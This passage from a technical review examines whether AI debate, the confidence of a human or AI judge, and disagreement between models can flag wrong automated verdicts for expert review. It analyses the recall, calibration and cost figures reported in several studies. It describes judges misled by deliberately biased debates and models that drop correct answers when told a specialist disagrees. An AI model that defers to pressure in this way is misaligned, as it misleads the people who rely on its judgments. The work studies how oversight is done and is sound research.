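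Kota tested this rule on the same 1,189 questions used to set its cut-off of 0.91, which is their median score, and the thesis describes the analysis as after the fact. The result is probably only slightly optimistic, since Kota did not search for the cut-off that gave the best accuracy, but 0.91 might not divide a new set of questions in half. Even if the questions were a random sample and independent of each other, 12 errors in 563 would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.7%. The actual uncertainty is probably greater, because the 1,189 questions come from only 703 markets, and two questions about one market are likely to go wrong together.

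Kota used 626 questions to measure how well a vote plus confidence separates right rulings from wrong ones. The study had no debate judge or expert, and nobody reviewed the questions.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, went further and gave the doubtful items to people. The task was to sort sentences from company reports into environmental, social, governance (together, ESG) or irrelevant. They tested the flag on 6,000 Korean sentences that ESG experts had already labelled. Three inexpensive models each decided whether a sentence was relevant, then which category it belonged to, and stated their confidence. A label became final only when enough models agreed with enough confidence. Otherwise the sentence went to an expert or, in the fully automatic version, to a debate that a stronger model judged. Here disagreement decides which items get a debate, whereas in the proposal for evaluations every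 item gets one.

Single models agreed with the experts on 79% to 80% of sentences. When all three models gave the same label, it matched the experts' label 87.06% of the time, and 95.33% of the time when the models also met a confidence threshold of 0.90. Lee and Kim do not report how many sentences each of these two figures covers, which makes them hard to use. They do report coverage for the whole procedure. In the table below, all three models must agree, and one threshold applies to the relevance step and the other to the category step. In the last two columns, the automated verdict for a flagged sentence is the label from the judged debate.

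| Confidence needed (relevance, category) | Coverage | Agreement with experts on covered sentences | Flag recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90 | 41.67% | 94.64% | 87% | 1.5 |
| 0.70, 0.90 | 48.17% | 91.04% | 76% | 1.5 |
| 0.90, 0.70 | 81.85% | 86.87% | 38% | 2.1 |
| 0.70, 0.70 | 85.90% | 85.66% | 30% | 2.1 |

The category threshold has the most effect on coverage and risk. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.70 roughly doubles coverage but raises selective risk from 5.4% to 13.1% when the relevance threshold stays at 0.90. Lee and Kim also tried accepting a label when two of the three models agreed on it. With both thresholds at 0.90, this covered 91.65% of sentences with 84.25% agreement, not much better than the 82.67% that the automatic procedure reached on all 6,000.

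Shu, Kota, and Lee and Kim worked on code, news events and company reports, and in each case the automated verdicts were wrong on 17% to 18% of items, which makes their lifts easier to compare than most. Flagging about one item in six for human review caught 32% of the errors in Shu's data, 44% in Kota's and 38% in Lee and Kim's. Kota had to flag more than half the items to catch around 90% of the errors, and Lee and Kim caught slightly less than that by flagging 58%.

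Lee and Kim claim about 99% accuracy when experts label the flagged sentences, but their own table does not support that figure. At the strictest setting, 134 of the 2,500 automatic labels differ from the experts' labels, so accuracy would be 97.8% even if experts labelled the other 3,500 sentences perfectly. At the loosest setting in the table, it would be about 88%.

Lee and Kim then built a new English data set of 18,270 sentences and had experts label the flagged ones. Experts had to review 49% of the sentences at the 0.90 thresholds and 12.7% at 0.70. They put the labelling cost at $236.6 and $81.3, against $511 for labelling everything by hand, which is a saving of 54% and 84%. These figures seem to leave out the cost of running the models, since the whole automatic run cost $106.78, more than the $81.3 total. Adding that amount would shrink the savings to about 33% and 63%. However,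 they priced the human work at ordinary annotators' wages, about 2.5 cents a sentence. ESG experts would cost more, so the savings from reviewing only flagged sentences would be larger.

No independent expert labels exist for those 18,270 sentences, so nobody can count the errors the flag missed, and the evidence is indirect. Lee and Kim trained classifiers on each version of the labels and tested them on 1,000 sentences that experts had labelled beforehand. A RoBERTa classifier scored 85.20% with the stricter flag, 84.10% with the looser one, and just over 82% with labels made without experts. The stricter flag required nearly four times as much expert reading as the looser one and raised the score by about one point. The experts saw the models' labels and reasons as they worked, so their labels were not fully independent of the models'.

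### When wrong answers are rare

In a July 2025 post, Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data, described a checker meant to catch wrong answers before they reach customers. The checker uses two debaters and a judge, all language models. Each debater first solves the problem independently. They debate only if they disagree with each other or with the answer under review, and the judge then gives a verdict. The company reports that the checker catches 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced data set, compared with 23% for a single model.

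These are a vendor's claims about its own product. They also describe the whole system, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the independent solving, the debate or the judge. Scale AI says the system also falsely flagged correct answers more often, by 29 percentage points on average, and considers this worthwhile. The post's text doesn't give the false-flag rate itself, but it must average at least 29%.

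Scale AI built its test sets so that half the answers were wrong. For some of them it had a pipeline of AI models write plausible wrong answers to public questions. A balanced set is a reasonable way to measure how many errors a checker catches, but it makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If R is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, F the share of right answers that it flags, and e the share of all answers that are wrong, then

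share of flags that are real errors = eR ÷ (eR + (1 − e)F).

Assume a false-flag rate of 30%, about the lowest that the reported rise allows, and apply the checker to 1,000 answers:

| | Half the answers wrong | 10% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 410 of 500 | 82 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 150 of 500 | 270 of 900 |
| Total flags | 560 | 352 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 73% | 23% |

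The checker is equally good in both columns, but the right-hand column has many more right answers to flag by mistake, so an expert reads more than four answers for every error found. Ten percent is realistic for Scale AI's own work, where the final human reviewers flagged 9% of data points before the company added the checker. Scale AI reports that this fell to 1% afterwards, but doesn't give a sample size. The company's standard process already gives every data point at least three rounds of human attention, so the checker there adds a layer of checking and doesn't decide which answers experts can skip.

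The single model looks better in the right-hand column too. If debate's false-flag rate is 30% and the rise was 29 points, the single model flags about 1% of right answers. Of the 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, it would flag 32, and 23 of those (72%) would be wrong. Debate would flag 320 more answers and catch 59 more errors, so catching each extra error would take more than five expert reviews, or about $407 at the scientists' $75 a review. This estimate is rough because the 29 points are an average over several data sets, while the 82% and 23% catch rates come from one. But evaluators who put the cost of a wrong verdict at $375, as in the earlier example, would do better to keep the single model.

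The same calculation applies to flags based on votes. Kota's flag for split or low-confidence questions catches 94% of the wrong rulings, but it also flags 435 of the 986 correct ones (44%). Since 17% of rulings are wrong, about three in ten flagged rulings are errors. If better models cut the share of wrong rulings to 5% and the 94% and 44% rates stayed the same, about one in ten flagged rulings would be an error.

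## The judge's uncertainty after a debate as the flag

Debaters with assigned sides always disagree, but the judge may still be sure or unsure of the verdict. The judge's uncertainty can therefore serve as a flag whether sides are assigned or chosen, and most experiments that measured judges' confidence assigned them. The flag helps only if judges are less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. Human judges seem to be slightly less confident when they are wrong. The evidence on AI judges is mixed, and in one setting they were more confident when they were wrong.

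### Ways to read a judge's doubt

The simplest way to measure a judge's uncertainty is to ask for a number, but what the number means depends on the wording of the question. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability on each of two answers, so a judge in complete doubt would put 50% on each. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). On that scale, a judge in complete doubt could sensibly answer 0, even though the verdict would still have a 50% chance of being right. Before applying a band such as 20% to 80% to ratings like these, evaluators must check how often verdicts with a given rating, such as 60, are right.

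Evaluators can measure an AI judge's uncertainty without asking how confident it is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so if the judge has to answer "correct" or "incorrect", evaluators can compare the probabilities of those two tokens. Researchers often express the comparison as log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "correct" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. Log-odds of 0 correspond to p = 50%, and log-odds of 2 to p ≈ 88%. Carro and colleagues took these measurements from three small open models.

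Companies that sell access to a model may withhold these probabilities. They were unavailable for the debater model in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The probabilities can also mislead if the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The verdict token then mostly follows from that reasoning, so its probability may be close to 100% even if a fresh attempt would reach the other answer.

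Evaluators can test for that by having the judge decide again. Repeating the same prompt does little if the model always picks its most likely next word, which is how Carro and colleagues ran the commercial models. They have to add some randomness to the model's word choice, or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the debaters' arguments.

AI judges often favour one position. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recommended showing the judge each question twice, with the answers and speakers swapped, which doubles the amount of judging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also found that judges favoured a position, more so in debate than in the other formats it tested. But judging both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, so it concluded that randomising the order of the answers was enough.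 That is reasonable for measuring an average, but a flag has to pick out individual items. Judging both orders helps with this, because a verdict that changes with the order is one that the arguments did not settle.

Carro and colleagues showed judges the same arguments in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second, so its verdict must have changed on at least 41% of the debates. The verdicts that stayed the same would be right between 72% and 100% of the time, depending on how much its errors in the two orders overlap, compared with 63% overall. Relying on unchanged verdicts fails with Gemma 3 4B, which was right 67.7% of the time in one order and 27.3% in the other. These figures imply that more than half of its unchanged verdicts were wrong.

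If token probabilities are available, evaluators can average the judge's log-odds across the two speaking orders. Suppose the log-odds for "correct" are 2.0 (88%) when that side speaks first and −0.5 (38%) when it speaks second. The average is 0.75, or 68%. If items between 20% and 80% go to an expert, this item would be flagged based on the average but not based on the first order alone. Averaging assumes that the judge's preference for the first speaker shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both orders.

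Several judges can also vote on the same debate, and a split vote can flag the item for expert review. The evaluators should count the votes before the judges discuss the debate. In three-judge panels made up of copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

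Another method needs access to a model's internals. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes to estimate how likely an AI judge's verdict is to be right, and found their estimates better calibrated than those of the other methods it compared. It suggests keeping human reviewers for uncertain decisions, but its judges did not read debates.

### Expected calibration error

To compare such readings, researchers often use the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the verdicts into ranges of confidence, usually ten percentage points wide. In each range they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and then average the gaps, weighting each range by the number of verdicts in it:

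ECE = Σ (verdicts in range ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose the flag in the running example sends the scientists every verdict in which the judge has less than 80% confidence. The 1,000 verdicts might divide like this:

| Judge's confidence in the verdict | Verdicts | Wrong | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 100 | 45 | 65% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
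| 70–80% | 100 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 18 | 85% | 91% | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 12 | 96% | 98% | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | | | 0.034 |

The ECE is 0.034, which is low.

A low ECE does not guarantee a useful flag. If the judge reported 90% confidence in every verdict, the ECE would be 0, since 90% of the verdicts are right, but the evaluators could not tell which items to send for review. If the number of reviews is fixed, a high ECE does no harm as long as the judge still ranks the items correctly. The ECE also does not show the direction of the error. In the table, the judge is overconfident between 60% and 70% and underconfident above 80%.

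### How well people's confidence tracks their errors

In 2023, Michael and colleagues had 19 people, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, argue and judge questions about science fiction stories. Debaters had the full story. Judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from it, and nearly all started with a probability close to 50% for each answer. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their final probabilities was 0.11 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy.

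A little of that difference may come from sample size. If the verdicts fell evenly into five ranges, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.06 after 154 verdicts and about 0.07 after 96, by chance.

For a flag, the most important figure is the accuracy of the confident verdicts, since those are the ones no expert would see. When judges of the human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. A cut-off at 95% would thus lower the error rate only from 16% to 12%. If half the verdicts passed that cut-off, sending the rest to experts would catch about 62% of the errors, a lift of 1.25. (Some of these errors may not be the judges' fault. From the debaters' feedback, Michael and colleagues estimated that disputable questions would hold even an ideal judge to about 92.5%.)

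Under the study's logarithmic scoring rule, judges began at about −1, the score for 50% confidence, and gained 0.09 per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, so they finished at about −0.76. Had they made the same choices but always reported 84% confidence, they would have averaged −0.63. Varying their confidence from debate to debate lowered their average score because the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Ranking the verdicts by confidence may still have been informative, but the probabilities could not have been used directly in a cost calculation like Chow's.

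Michael and colleagues also ran debates between two copies of GPT-4, with human judges. The judges' accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, and their ECE was 0.16 and 0.17 respectively. So debate's apparent calibration advantage depended on skilled human debaters. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely engaged with its opponent's points, so these results are weak evidence about the far stronger models available now.

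The judges' behaviour also gave some warning of wrong verdicts. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in one, the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggested making judges wait one more round in both situations. Evaluators could also flag items that show either pattern.

The researchers also saw a use for the judge's uncertainty when a debate ends in a stalemate, which may happen if a question leads both debaters to arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. They hoped that "by eliciting judge uncertainty, we can fail gracefully in these cases", so that the judge would at least not confidently believe the wrong answer. They added that this requires well-calibrated judges, and that their own were not well calibrated at high confidence.

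*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports similar results from a larger study of people with stronger prior opinions. In it, 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19, judged factual claims about the disease before and after exchanges with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each kind.

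The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy score and only slightly worse than the debate score. A judge who was right 70.1% of the time and always said 70% would have scored 0.21. As in the earlier study, people were overconfident after both debate and consultancy, and most overconfident when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

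Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by about 10 points after debate, compared with about 20 after consultancy. Any such rise is harmful because it moves wrong verdicts away from the uncertain range that experts would check.

The same study's results give an estimate of how much a second judge would help. GPT-4o, judging the debates without an assigned persona, agreed with the human judge 67.9% of the time and was almost exactly as accurate as the human, at 69.8%. If those figures describe the same sessions, sending an expert the 32% of items on which the two judges disagreed would catch about 54% of GPT-4o's errors, a lift of 1.7. Both judges would be wrong on about 14% of items, and those items would not reach an expert.

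### Confidence as a filter

Carro and colleagues tested the flag more directly than anyone else. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair from assigned sides, each writing three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 507 responses across five experiments. Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence, read the debate, and then chose and rated again.

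In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but accuracy started below chance, and a final accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is compatible with guessing. The debates corrected mistaken beliefs more often than they created them, with 19 people moving to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one, but this doesn't show that people could mark such statements reliably.

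In a third experiment, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a question on a related one. They scored 58.4% on that question, compared with 50.6% on the statement they had seen before the debate, but the difference was not significant. In the remaining two experiments, people also discussed the debate with each other or with two AI models. Discussion among people raised their average confidence from 66 to 71, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Evaluators who use a panel of human judges should therefore record each judge's confidence before any discussion, just as they should record debaters' positions before a debate.

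Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from the main debate experiment and the discussion experiments, then measured the accuracy of those with confidence at or above a threshold. Accuracy was 61.3% with no threshold, 74.0% with a threshold of 75 and 75.0% with a threshold of 85, which only 27.6% of the judgments met. They conclude that confidence after a debate is "a meaningful signal of correctness."

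They did not send the other judgments to experts, but their figures show what would happen if someone did. For 1,000 judgments and a threshold of 85:

| | Sent to experts | Verdict stands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict wrong | 318 | 69 | 387 |
| Verdict right | 406 | 207 | 613 |
| Total | 724 | 276 | 1,000 |

The flag catches 318 of the 387 errors, or 82%, but it sends 72.4% of the items to experts. Random selection at the same rate would catch 72.4% of the errors, so the lift is only 1.1, and the highest possible lift at that flag rate is 1.4. Of the flagged verdicts, 44% are wrong, compared with 25% of the unflagged ones, so the unflagged verdicts would still be too unreliable to publish. At 45 minutes each, 724 reviews would take 543 hours, more than three times the hours available to the evaluators in the running example.

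The estimate is also rough. The sizes of the debate and human discussion groups suggest a pool of about 220 people, in which case only about 60 judgments reached the threshold. With so few, the true accuracy of confident verdicts could be anywhere from 64% to 86%, and the lift anywhere from 1.0 to 1.2. A threshold of 75 gave almost the same accuracy as 85 and kept more verdicts, so evaluators who use this flag should probably prefer 75.

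In another experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 people judged debates that the researchers had manipulated to exploit a cognitive bias in favour of one side. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully with confidence. Accepting the verdicts of the 86 people who chose the two highest confidence ratings, without expert review, would have let through more wrong verdicts than right ones. These people made up 29% of the judges, close to the share that passed the threshold of 85 in the other experiment. The odds of choosing the biased side also rose by 19% with each point of confidence, although that estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048).

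The two findings are compatible. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study were told to persuade, but nobody had built a specific bias into their arguments. When somebody does, the features that mislead the judge may also make the judge feel sure. This could happen unintentionally in an evaluation if people happen to find a model's wrong answers convincing.

Adding more lay judges would not help much at this level of accuracy. Suppose three people, each right 61.3% of the time, judge the same debate and make their errors independently. They would split on 71% of items. Sending every split to an expert would catch 83% of the majority's errors, a lift of about 1.2. That lift is hardly better than one person's confidence rating gives, and getting it takes three times as much reading. Judges who read the same arguments probably share some errors, which would lower the recall.

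### AI judges

Human judges are also slow. The sessions on COVID-19 claims averaged about 11 minutes, so judging 1,000 debates that way would take about 183 hours before any scientist looked at an item. Evaluators who want to mark answers in bulk would use an AI judge, so they need to know whether its confidence works as a flag.

Carro and colleagues report accuracy and average confidence for AI judges, but not the threshold test. The five commercial models they used were right on 85% to 93% of the statements before debate, presumably because many of the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

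Average confidence after the debate was within about six points of accuracy for all five, which looks like decent calibration. But an average cannot show whether the confidence was lower on the items the judge got wrong. The published counts do allow a test of a different signal, whether the judge's verdict after the debate differs from the one it gave before reading it. The last three columns treat that change as the flag:

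| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Average confidence after | Flag rate | Flag recall | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 84.7 | 11.6% | 43% (17 of 40) | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.8 | 9.6% | 37% (11 of 30) | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 95.4 | 10.7% | 65% (11 of 17) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 87.1 | 7.6% | 11% (2 of 19) | 1.4 |
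| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.9 | 3.0% | 0% (0 of 8) | 0 |

Across the five judges, about half of the changed verdicts (41 of 83) were wrong, compared with 8% of the unchanged ones. Checking only the changed verdicts would cover 8.5% of the items and catch 36% of the errors, a lift of 4.2. This signal requires one extra call to the judge per item. It is weak or useless for the two judges that debate helped most, because most of their changes were corrections.

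The people in the main debate experiment show the same pattern more strongly. Of the 23 who changed their answers, 19 ended up right, while only 34 of the 69 who kept their answers were right. Flagging the changed answers would have caught 4 of 39 errors, a lift of 0.4, which is worse than random. A change of mind suggests an error when the judge already knew the subject and was persuaded to drop the right answer, but it suggests a correction when the judge knew little beforehand. An AI judge might be in either position on hard science answers, so evaluators would need to find out which before using this signal. The counts are also small, and each debate appears twice in them, once in each order.

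The three small open models did worse. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy for any of them, and it reduced Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemma's average confidence nevertheless stayed between 93.5 and 99.9 in every condition, so a threshold of 85 would have left most of its verdicts unflagged even though its accuracy had fallen to about chance.

Carro and colleagues measured how well confidence separates right from wrong verdicts only for panels of judges in which they had planted beliefs. Their instructions gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, such as that nobody has managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. For judges with a true belief, the AUROC of confidence after the debate was between 0.83 and 0.89, high enough to make a good flag. For judges with a false belief, it was between 0.10 and 0.37. Chance is 0.5, so these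 judges tended to be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, and an uncertainty flag would have sent experts the wrong items. Agreement with the planted belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being right added only 3.5.

These judges had false beliefs because their instructions told them to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have conflicted, since they also asked the judge to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Part of the effect could be a model playing its role, but the mechanism doesn't require a prompt. A judge that absorbed a misconception in training may also be most confident when an argument confirms it, and the evidence in a debate can mislead a judge with no such belief.

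## Whether debate flags errors better than cheaper signals

A debate can reduce the errors left among the unreviewed verdicts by making the automated verdicts more accurate or by directing experts more accurately to the verdicts that are still wrong. In the running example, 10% of the verdicts are wrong, the flag rate is 20% and the flag recall is 70%, which leaves a selective risk of 3.75%. Cutting the wrong verdicts from 10% to 7% would lower that to about 2.6%, and so would raising the recall from 70% to 79%. Most experiments on debate measure only the accuracy of the verdicts. Either way, debate is worth using only if a cheaper signal can't achieve the same reduction.

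### What each signal costs

The table shows how many model calls are needed to mark one item. The count excludes the call that wrote the answer, because the model under evaluation has already made it.

| Signal | Model calls per item |
|---|---|
| One model marks the answer, and its confidence or the length of its reasoning is the signal | 1 |
| The same, plus a second model's surprise at the answer | 1, plus one reading in which the second model writes nothing |
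| One critique, then a judge | 2 |
| Three models vote without discussion | 3 |
| Three models vote, discuss once and vote again | 6 |
| Two-round debate with a judge | 6 |

The last count follows the format of Elasky and colleagues, with one call for the critic's position, four for the speeches and one for the judge. The number of calls is a crude measure of compute because later speakers also read everything that came before.

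*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) reports costs in tokens and dollars. Its judges picked the better of two answers to conversational questions, and the paper measures accuracy as agreement with human preferences. In the one-round version, three advocates defend each answer, a judge scores the defences and five jurors vote.

| Procedure | Tokens | Cost | Accuracy |
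|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 850 | $0.09 | 72.5% |
| One-round debate | 3,050 | $0.31 | 85.1% |
| Multi-round debate | 4,650 | $0.47 | 86.3% |

According to the paper's text, the multi-round debate uses 4.65 times as many tokens as a single judge, but these figures give a ratio of about 5.5. The token counts may also be too low if they include what each model reads, because five jurors who each read the question, both answers and the arguments should alone need more than 3,050 tokens.

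Debate's extra cost is still small compared with the cost of a scientist's time. One-round debate adds 22 cents per item, or $220 for the 1,000 science answers, which is the price of three expert reviews. Flag A's last 200 reviews cost $1,000 for each error they caught, so debate would pay for itself if it helped the scientists catch one more error. If a review costs only $2, the same $220 would pay for 110 reviews, and debate would have to help catch many more errors to justify its cost.

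Harrasse and colleagues' breakdown casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from debating. Accuracy was 72.5% with one juror, 81.3% with five, and 85.1% when each of the five had a different persona, such as a retired ethics professor, so most of the improvement came from adding votes. The lone juror also had the same accuracy as the single judge, who saw no debate. Either the lone juror saw no debate, in which case the breakdown doesn't isolate the effect of debate, or reading the debate didn't improve accuracy. Further rounds made little difference. The multi-round debates had stopped by the second round in 58% of cases, and forcing them to continue after the scores had settled changed only 6% of the verdicts.

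### What a critique adds to a judge's verdict

Elasky and colleagues isolated the contribution of the arguments more carefully. They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect", which weights the two labels equally however many items belong to each. The F1 score for a label is twice the number of items the judge rightly gave that label, divided by the sum of the number of items the judge gave it and the number that should have received it.

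Suppose 800 of the 1,000 science answers are correct, and the judge makes 50 wrong passes and 50 wrong fails. The F1 score for "correct" is 2 × 750 ÷ (800 + 800), or 0.94. For "incorrect" it is 2 × 150 ÷ (200 + 200), or 0.75, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.84. A judge who passed every answer would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Macro-F1 suits a comparison with consultancy because a consultant who defends an answer makes the judge more inclined to pass it, whether or not the answer is correct.

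The judge always saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
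| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Elasky and colleagues then removed the speeches and let the judge read only the answer and the critic's first message. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict as after the full debate on 94% to 99% of the problems, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. The shorter version didn't help in the pairings where debate hadn't. For labelling answers, they suggest a single independent critique followed by a judge, which takes two calls instead of the six in a full debate.

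More text from the same side did not provide the benefit of a critic. When two consultants each defended their own answer, macro-F1 rose by a non-significant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

How much the critique appears to add depends heavily on how good the judge is without it. Elasky and colleagues reran the larger Qwen pairing with a simpler judge prompt, and again with a judge as large as the debaters:

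| What the judge read | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Answer and consultant's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The score is about 0.85 in every column with a critique and ranges from 0.66 to 0.80 without one. The simpler prompt dropped four instructions, including one to distrust the proposer's defence, and this change alone cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the larger judge cut it to 3.3. An evaluator who can use a stronger judge therefore gets most of the benefit from one call, although adding a critique still improved that judge's score by 4.6 points over seeing the answer alone.

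Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with a two-part condition. The first part is that the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the answer alone. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic's macro-F1 was little or no better than the judge's (0.7 points higher in one, slightly lower in the other). The models checked answers better than they produced them in all five pairings, so that ability alone was not enough for debate to succeed.

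Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues scored transcripts for whether the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the pairings where debate helped, judges did so in at least 78% of transcripts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of transcripts after consultancy, 31% after debate and 16% after a lone critique. It tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

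Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the data can't show which part matters. The data also cover only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis. Evaluators can test it on their own items by having experts mark a small set and scoring the critic and the lone judge against those marks.

These results don't show how well debate flags errors, because Elasky and colleagues report neither the judge's confidence nor how the judge's and critic's errors overlapped. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own. If the judge largely adopts the critic's verdict, its agreement afterwards is weak evidence that the critic was right. With the same two calls, evaluators could instead have the judge mark the answer before it sees the critique, and send the item to an expert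 when the judge's and critic's marks differ.

### How discussion removes a useful disagreement

Discussion can make the verdicts more accurate and still leave more errors after expert review. In the earlier example, two systems each mark 100 of the 1,000 items wrongly and share 60 of those errors. They disagree on 80 items, and the first system, whose marks are the automated verdicts, is wrong on 40 of them. If the scientists review all 80, the 60 shared errors remain.

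Suppose the systems discuss the disputed items before review, and the first changes its verdict on 30 of the 40 where it was wrong and on 10 of the 40 where it was right, while the second never does. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 100 to 80. But the systems now disagree on only 40 items, and reviewing those catches just 10 errors, so 70 remain. Ten of those 70 verdicts were right before the discussion, and a scientist would have reviewed them without it. The evaluators save 40 reviews, but using those on random items would catch only about three more errors.

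This system revised its wrong verdicts three times as often as its right ones. Real models are often less selective. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt containing the evidence. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant specialising in the field disagreed, without giving any reasons. Accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points.

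Let a be the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers that the model abandons, and b the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Revision raises accuracy only if (1 − a)b is greater than ah, that is, if

b ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a).

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is nine, meaning it must correct wrong answers at nine times the rate it abandons right ones to break even. If it gives 1,000 answers and abandons 5% of the 900 right ones, it loses 45 and has to correct 45 of its 100 wrong answers to make up for them. All five models revised wrong answers more readily than right ones, but none reached its threshold. Two small open models came within about 20% of theirs, while the three commercial models would have had to be three to five times more selective. In a smaller test with four newer models and 250 questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its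 threshold.

The source's claimed expertise explains only part of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers when the dissenter was labeled a specialist and 10.0% when it was anonymous. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the specialist label did not lower accuracy further, so the disagreement itself caused the loss. In another test, adding a short argument to the specialist's disagreement raised reversals by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points, but the prompts also differed in length, so the argument may not explain the whole increase.

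The nine-to-one rule is too strict for most debates in which debaters choose their own sides. It applies in full when an opponent is assigned a side or a critic objects to nearly everything. Tang and Lin's dissenter contradicted every answer, so the disputed answers were right as often as answers overall. When two equally accurate systems give independent yes-or-no verdicts, half of the disputed verdicts are wrong, and the threshold drops to one-to-one.

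Other evidence is mixed on how readily models converge. Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave way far more often than those in the majority, and accuracy fell in Kota's run with discussion, though that run's first answers were probably worse. By contrast, in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models debated 50 opinion questions about political and social issues, and each model's final choice matched its initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so models had little reason to defer to a peer, and the study can't show whether keeping a position was wise.

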